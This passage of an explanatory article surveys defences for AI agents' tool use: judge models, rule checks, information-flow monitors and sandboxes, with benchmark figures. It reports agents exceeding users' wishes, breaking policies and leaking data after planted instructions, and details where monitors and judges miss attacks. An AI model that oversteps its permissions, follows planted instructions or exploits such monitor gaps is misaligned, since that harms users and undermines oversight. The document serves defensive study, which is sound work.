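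In the most worrying test, the researchers had a language model write 600 commands in response to harmful requests and ran them in a sandbox. With no guard, 449 worked. CARE's rules alone reduced that to 224, but adding the judge raised it to 315 because the judge approved commands that the rules would have blocked. The researchers suggest this happened because the same model wrote and judged the commands. They recommend the rules-only version to anyone who cares more about preventing harm than about avoiding interruptions.

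CARE checks one command at a time, without access to the user's request or the earlier conversation. Its judge would therefore be unable to tell whether the user wanted a deletion, and it can miss an attack spread over several ordinary-looking commands. Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. They advise using CARE alongside a sandbox, not in place of one.

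### Three ways to decide from the same facts

CARE's rules and its judge saw different commands, so its results don't show which of them decides better. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, made that comparison directly. They gave the same facts about the same cases to three decision-makers:

- **Logic rules:** the author states conditions, such as "deny a tool that can run commands and also uses the network", and a solver works out what follows from them.
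- **Heuristics:** an ordinary program adds up risk scores and applies thresholds and hand-written checks.
- **A language model:** gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, receives the policy and the facts in a prompt.

For the first task, deciding whether to admit a tool, Ravindran and Deochake used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools kept the descriptions and normal functions of real tools but also did something harmful, such as sending a document's contents elsewhere. The second task was to allow or block 20 uses of tools, given what the user's task permitted.

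| Facts available | Logic rules | Heuristics | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting tools: description only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| … plus system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| … plus effects seen in trial runs | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| … plus analysis of the source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |
| Allowing uses: all facts, plus the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence mattered more than the method. All three methods did no better than chance when given only descriptions, but each classified 14 of the 16 tools correctly when given the effects from trial runs. More evidence could also cause errors: when source code revealed that some harmless tools had dangerous abilities, the heuristics rejected five of the eight harmless tools. A terminal controller and a malicious copy of it both need to run programs, so that ability doesn't show which is malicious.

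Ravindran and Deochake point out that they developed the scenarios and the policy together, so the perfect scores on the second task mainly confirm that all three methods follow the policy. Even with 20 randomly chosen cases, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The model's accuracy dropped to 75% when its prompt was shortened to keep the facts but not the explicit rules. It blocked four permitted uses and allowed one forbidden use. The heuristics' accuracy dropped to 80% without their rules about combinations of actions. Those rules catch leaks like the salary-file example, such as reading a database and then updating a project page on an outside service.

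The model used about 3,300 tokens (the word fragments suppliers charge for) on every use it judged. The solver cost almost nothing to run, but people had to write, test and maintain the logic rules. The model required some of that work too, since it needed explicit rules in its prompt to match the other two.

Ravindran and Deochake caution that the model received structured facts, a clear policy and a fixed answer format. It did not have to inspect raw code to find out what each tool does, which is the difficult part. They consider models useful inside a system like this but less convincing as security authorities on their own.

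### Claude Code's auto mode

The judge in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's instructions. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained that the company had added the mode because of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after enough approval requests. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running most commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of these requests. The alternatives were a sandbox, which somebody must configure for each new capability, or a setting that skipped approval and offered no protection.

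Users could also write allow rules, but these tended to become very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules permitted any code in a given programming language. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the judge.

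In many of the mistakes that worried Anthropic, the agent misread what the user wanted. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule could block every such deletion, including those that users ask for, but it couldn't distinguish those from mistakes.

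Auto mode still uses rules for the easy cases, letting the agent read files and edit those inside the project without asking the judge. Most other actions go to the judge, which first gives a quick yes or no under instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews it again, this time writing out its reasoning. If it then blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

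Anthropic published error rates for the quick check and for the full process:

| Test | Quick check | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 19 in 20 false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for agents that nobody is attacking, but also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

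Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on what the judge replaces. By August users were approving 97% of requests, but most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

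These testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and might have been more careful with their own files. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for a judge to assess than an ambiguous one. But the gap is so large that auto mode is very probably safer than a typical user clicking through requests. Anthropic doesn't claim that it is safer than a careful user, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode.

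How much a judge adds also depends on the model it guards. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the judge had few successful attacks to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, turning on the equivalent reviewer cut successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so these results don't measure how well either judge stops an attacker who adapts to it.

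### Varied work, ordinary-looking harm and misleading text

A baseline is only useful if future work resembles past work. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post for the security company Splunk, Sharad notes that agents fit neither of the baselines security teams already have, which are for people and for routine automation. Agents work much faster than people, so a baseline for people may produce many false alarms. They also change their plans as they go, so a monitor that treats them as routine automation may miss the behaviour that matters.

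*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse detectors can perform when the task changes. The main data set contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks. Zavrak trained the detectors on labelled sessions of both kinds and scored them by the chance that they would rank a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

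| What the detector could use | Test tasks also in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a fingerprint of the arguments, response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| The text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The first detector had mostly learned which tools went with which task, which was nearly useless when the tasks changed. The text of the calls was more useful on new tasks. A detector that used this text and a different learning method scored 0.975 on them, catching 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagging 7% of harmless ones. On a second data set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no detector caught more than about two-thirds of the attacks, and the detectors wrongly flagged between a fifth and a third of the harmless sessions.

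Even the good results may be somewhat too high, because a detector could have learned to recognise one model's style. All the attacked sessions in the main set came from a single model, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak's detectors also examine a session after it has finished, which helps an investigator but is too late to stop a payment.

Behavioural monitors and language-model judges had most trouble with harm that looked like ordinary work. In one run, a detector caught 87% of sessions in which an attacker had changed both the arguments of a tool call and the response. When only the arguments had changed, it caught 21 of 57 sessions, or 37%. A call with one file name swapped for another looks like any other call to open a file. An overeager agent poses the same problem without an attacker, because its actions can look like sensible steps towards finishing the task.

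A judge can use the user's request to recognise some of these cases, but anything it reads can also mislead it. Anthropic therefore shows auto mode's judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might argue persuasively for a bad action, and tool results, such as web pages, which might contain planted instructions. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

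Hiding the agent's messages and tool results from the judge makes some actions harder to assess. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the judge can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tested the judge with other inputs. When the judge saw the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes. When it saw neither these nor the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

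The user's own words can also mislead the judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by revising the judge's instructions, but found no revision that was worth its side effects.

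Auto mode's judge missed 12% of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. If the software looks up the destination first, the judge doesn't have to infer whether the repository is public.

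## Which rules hold however a tool call is worded?

Software can look up whether a customer has already had a refund, so a rule based on such a fact doesn't depend on the text of a request.

### A refund rule

Suppose an online shop gives its agent a refund tool with two arguments, an order number and a sum in euros. The tool pays only if the order exists, the sum is no more than the customer paid, and nobody has refunded the order before. If *D* is the shop's database, the tool allows a refund of *s* on order *o* exactly when

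*o* ∈ *D* and *s* ≤ paid(*o*) and refunded(*o*) = 0

Say that order 1041 cost €60 and has had no refund, while order 1042 cost €25, which the shop has already paid back.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €60 on order 1041 | Allowed | All three conditions hold |
| Refund €80 on order 1041 | Refused | The customer paid only €60 |
| Refund €25 on order 1042 | Refused | The customer has already had a refund |
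| Refund €10 on order 1043 | Refused | There is no such order |

A customer who wants an €80 refund on order 1041 may persuade the agent by asking politely, threatening to sue or writing in Portuguese, and a fraudster may do so by hiding the request in an attachment. But the agent can only act on the request by sending the tool an order number and a sum, and the tool refuses €80 for order 1041 whatever persuaded the agent. Retrying works only if the agent asks for €60 or less, which the shop is willing to pay. The ban on a second refund is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce it.

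The rule depends on careful engineering. If the amount is sent as text, one program may read "60,00" as sixty and another as six thousand, a smaller version of the mismatch between checker and shell. Sending a whole number of cents avoids this. The check and the payment must also happen as a single step, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass the check before either refund is recorded.

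### AgentSpec and Progent

Researchers had proposed general languages for rules like this by early 2025. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is the transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user first. For the refund, the enforcement would be to stop the call.

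AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions in tests, but whether a rule still works when a tool call is reworded depends on what the rule checks. One example rule checks whether a person is a family member, which software can look up regardless of how the tool call is worded. Another checks whether a command is destructive. If the software decides that from the command's text, the rule is a signature-style rule in a new format. Automatically written rules also left gaps. Those that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for agents that control robots had 96% precision but only 71% recall.

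*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each task its own allowlist of tools and arguments. If a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, the policy lets the agent read those emails and message that account. One of the emails may contain a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

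A language model writes this policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. Since a planted instruction could also corrupt these proposals, a solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. Changes that add permissions need approval, while those that only remove permissions take effect immediately. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, only 6% of changes needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

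Progent could limit the shop's agent to order 1041 for one conversation. But its rules cover tool names and arguments, so they would not reflect an earlier refund unless the agent had looked it up and the model had written the result into the policy.

### Four checks at an airline desk

The customer-service tasks in τ²-bench include an airline whose written policy says which bookings an agent may cancel. The cancellation tool checks only that the booking exists, so an agent could break the policy, report success and leave a log that looked fine. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

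They wrote four short checks that run before any change to the database:

- A cancellation must be allowed by the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip.
- A baggage change must charge correctly and must not remove bags.
- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before changing it.

Each check reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. None of them uses a language model.

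| Share of runs that succeeded | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, five runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| All 50 tasks, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| The 26 tasks where a check rejected something (five runs) | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The other 24 tasks (five runs) | 46.7% | 51.7% |

In the five-run test, the checks rejected 132 calls in 83 of the 250 runs. Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish its work because the benchmark scores the final state of the database, which a forbidden cancellation spoils without the agent noticing. When a check blocks the cancellation, the database stays correct, and the agent is told why and can try something permitted. Some of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block, but Reddy and colleagues did not test them separately. Blocking doesn't always help, and on one task the agent kept getting the same rejection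 and failed all five times.

In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one. The cancellation check used the booking record rather than the customer's story. Ravindran and Deochake had likewise found, when comparing decision-makers, that the evidence mattered more than the method.

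Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check. In an audit, all 161 of its rejections were correct, but only two of the baggage check's 42 were. A fixed rule repeats any mistake its author wrote into it, so each rule needs its own audit. These checks also let a call through if they crashed, which avoids blocking good calls but suspends the protection.

The same approach did not help in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. This supports putting the rule inside the tool, as the shop did. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the airline checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, nobody has repeated that test, and newer models may break the policy less often.

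### From a written policy to checks

Someone has to write and maintain checks like these. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that produces them from a policy document. People first prepare a list of conditions that software can evaluate, such as "the order has not been delivered" or "the user has confirmed". NOMOS then works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
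2. A language model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times, and only matches that a majority of the attempts agree on can survive.
3. A program compares each candidate rule with the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

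The third step was essential. The retail policy tells agents to establish a customer's identity before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools that establish identity, so no conversation could have got past it. Other candidates required the user's approval just to check a flight's status, or depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have. NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones for faults like these. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the filtering, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

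A rule can also work as written but forbid the wrong thing. A phone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the model turned this into a ban on payment requests for overdue bills. To find such mistakes, NOMOS replays the rules over recordings of an agent that ran without them. The ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, so the replay flagged it. The replay flagged nothing for the airline or the retailer, even though one airline rule, against modifying the cheapest tickets, also refused cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

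While the agent works, NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Suppose a planted instruction leads the shop's agent to claim that the customer has confirmed a refund. The refund stays blocked because no message from the customer contains a confirmation. The amount paid must also come from the order lookup, not from the agent's summary of it. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so an agent must ask again before retrying a failed booking.

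Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its database changes without NOMOS and 2.6% with it. For the retail agent, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The rates without NOMOS drop to 36.8% and 13.6% if the confirmation requirement is read as allowing a single "yes" to cover several changes. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS.

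Task success rose from 39% to 48% for the airline and fell from 52% to 50% for the retailer, but chance could explain both changes. The airline agent also became significantly more likely to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a row.

NOMOS's developers also compared it with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same model for both. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures came from requests to pay a bill without naming the account, because a policy written from such a request can't specify the right account. NOMOS required the payee to appear in the user's messages or the account's history. This also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only on the bill. The developers wrote the banking policy themselves, since AgentDojo doesn't supply one.

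### Where the data came from

Suppose the shop's agent opens an attachment to a complaint, reads several customers' order records and emails an outside address. As with the salary file, each call may be harmless on its own, but together they may mean that the attachment contained an instruction to leak the records.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that keeps a graph of events. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, linked to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which a definition can refer to itself. In simplified notation, the rule against leaks is:

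```text
Tainted(e)  if  e is untrusted input
Tainted(e)  if  e depends on d, and Tainted(d)

Secret(e)   if  e is sensitive data
Secret(e)   if  e depends on d, and Secret(d)

Deny(a)     if  a sends data outside, and Tainted(a), and Secret(a)
```

The attachment is labeled untrusted and the order records are labeled sensitive. The email depends on both, so FORGE blocks it no matter how the agent words it. If the agent asks a second agent to send the email, both labels carry over, because the email depends on that request and the request depends on the attachment and the records. FORGE would allow an email sent before the agent opened the records.

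FORGE can't detect which parts of a conversation a model used, so it treats each output as depending on everything the model had read. If the shop's complaints count as untrusted and its orders as sensitive, the rule also blocks the reply telling a customer that the refund is on its way. The shop would need an exception, perhaps for messages to the address on the customer's own order.

Palumbo and colleagues first tested whether an agent would leak secrets when its prompt told it not to. It sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE's rules, it never did, and it still sent every legitimate email. In a medical research system whose agents need a supervisor's approval to query US drug labels, agents made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. Every answer was correct in both cases. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average success across three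 large models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. A typical FORGE decision took less than a millisecond.

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action will run if it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. It covers tool calls through the agent software it supports and web requests through two common libraries. The guarantee does not cover a program that opens a network connection in some other way.

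### Limits on what an agent can reach

Operators can also restrict what is available to an agent, so that some actions are impossible whether or not a check notices them.

| Restriction | What it makes impossible | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools | Calling any other tool | Misusing a listed tool |
| Narrow tool | Any effect the tool doesn't offer | Using it on the wrong order or person |
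| Limited credentials | Anything the outside service refuses to that account | Anything the account may do |
| Operating-system sandbox | Reaching files or networks outside the set limits, from any program inside | Damage to permitted files and leaks to permitted sites |

Whoever writes an allowlist doesn't have to foresee every dangerous action, whereas most of the denylists that Chen and Lin examined missed some. But an allowlist only helps if the tools on it are narrow, since one that includes a command line permits nearly anything.

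Limited credentials still work when every check on the agent's side has failed. Suppose the shop's account with its payment company can issue refunds of up to €200 and do nothing else. If the agent bypassed the refund tool with its own program, the payment company would still refuse a refund of €5,000. But it would probably refund €60 on the wrong order, because it doesn't have the shop's records.

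*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that each component have no credentials unless somebody explicitly grants them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies this to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Its example sandbox for agent-written code has no token for identifying itself to the rest of the system. The paper also warns that ordinary containers, a common way to separate programs, share the core of the operating system, so a single flaw there can let a program escape.

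A sandbox built into the operating system covers more than the agent's own calls. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code's sandbox limits file and network access for every script and program a command starts. Such protection can be fast. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agent code that starts in about five milliseconds.

The permitted routes still need attention. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and that one allowed to write to a project can damage that project's code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along network routes it had allowed.

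### Why a shell needs enforcement below the text

The effects of a command, unlike those of a call to the refund tool, may not be apparent until it runs. The shop's agent might use the same command to run a report script on Monday and Tuesday. If somebody changed the script in between, Tuesday's run may delete the order records, and no rule that checks only the command can distinguish it from Monday's.

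Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, therefore let a command run under observation before deciding whether to accept its effects. Flowsh, their shell for agents, works like this:

1. It starts the command in a sandbox and records which files and network sources the command reads. Each source has labels for how secret and how trustworthy it is.
2. It holds any changes to files in a temporary layer, where other programs can't use them.
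3. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take back data that has left the computer.
4. When the command ends, it applies the file changes if the policy allows them. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject them together.

The labels stay with the saved files, so secret data remains marked secret when the agent opens it in another session. Users also answer questions about the changes and destinations Flowsh has identified, rather than about a line of code whose effects are hard to guess.

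Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed office task, and less than a twentieth as many on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 8 and 10 percentage points lower. In a separate test with nobody available to approve actions, none of 19 planted attacks succeeded, even when the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after reading the planted text.

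*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules in the core of the operating system, where a command inside a script is as visible as one the agent types itself. The paper also examines the instructions that 64 software projects give their coding agents, and finds 1,361 that require or forbid something. Software could in principle check 83% of these against the agent's actions or files, but only about a quarter of that 83% include everything a rule needs. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" leaves out the command that runs the tests.

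ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details by writing rules for itself. These rules can add restrictions but can't loosen those set by the operator. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

Enforcement at this level can still depend on a program's name. Zheng and colleagues note that an ActPlane rule against running Git, a program for managing code, doesn't cover another program that does the same job. A rule about a program's effects, such as which servers the computer may contact, would cover both.

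The sandbox in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) confines an agent's changes to one working folder and cuts off the network, however the agent words its commands. These limits still allow the agent to delete everything in that folder, so the sandbox also has a pattern filter for mass deletion, and that filter depends on how the commands are worded.

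### Missing rules, permitted harm and lost usefulness

The shop's refund rule would allow a refund of minus €50 on order 1041, since the order exists, −50 is less than 60 and the customer has had no refund. Depending on the payment system, this might charge the customer €50. The rule also doesn't specify where the money goes. The NOMOS rules for the retailer had the same omission. Of the 40 violations that remained, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one of which covered the destination of refunds.

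Some harmful tool calls break no rule. A customer who received order 1041 can claim that it never arrived and collect €60, because nothing in the database contradicts the claim. In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking agent, NOMOS kept the money from the attacker, but the agent still made a payment that the user hadn't asked for. The policy allowed these payments because they went to people the user had paid before. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks and cost $41,250 in all. Yu and colleagues also warn that the history is only as reliable as the process that writes it, so a false entry could make a stranger look like a known payee.

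Rules on tool calls don't govern what an agent tells its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, and it also applies to NOMOS. Four of the five successful attacks on NOMOS's travel agent only had to make the agent recommend a particular hotel.

Tighter rules would prevent more harm but would also block more ordinary work. The table shows results on AgentDojo with and without each defence. The two studies used different models and attacks, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

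| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS, office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack messages | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Tool allowlist for each task (Palumbo and colleagues) | 14.1% → 3.1% | 83.7% → 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules on the origin of each action's details | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
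| FORGE, no important action after reading untrusted text | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |

In that study, a plain allowlist of tools stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with the smallest loss of completed work. FORGE's rules stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent then completed noticeably less work.

How much NOMOS disrupted legitimate tasks varied so widely because of how users give instructions. People who want to pay someone usually name the payee or have paid them before, so a rule that requires one or the other seldom blocks a legitimate payment. On Slack, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what a planted instruction would have it do. NOMOS's rule blocks both because the user named neither link. The operator could add an exception for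 links from colleagues, but an attacker who took over a colleague's account could then use it.
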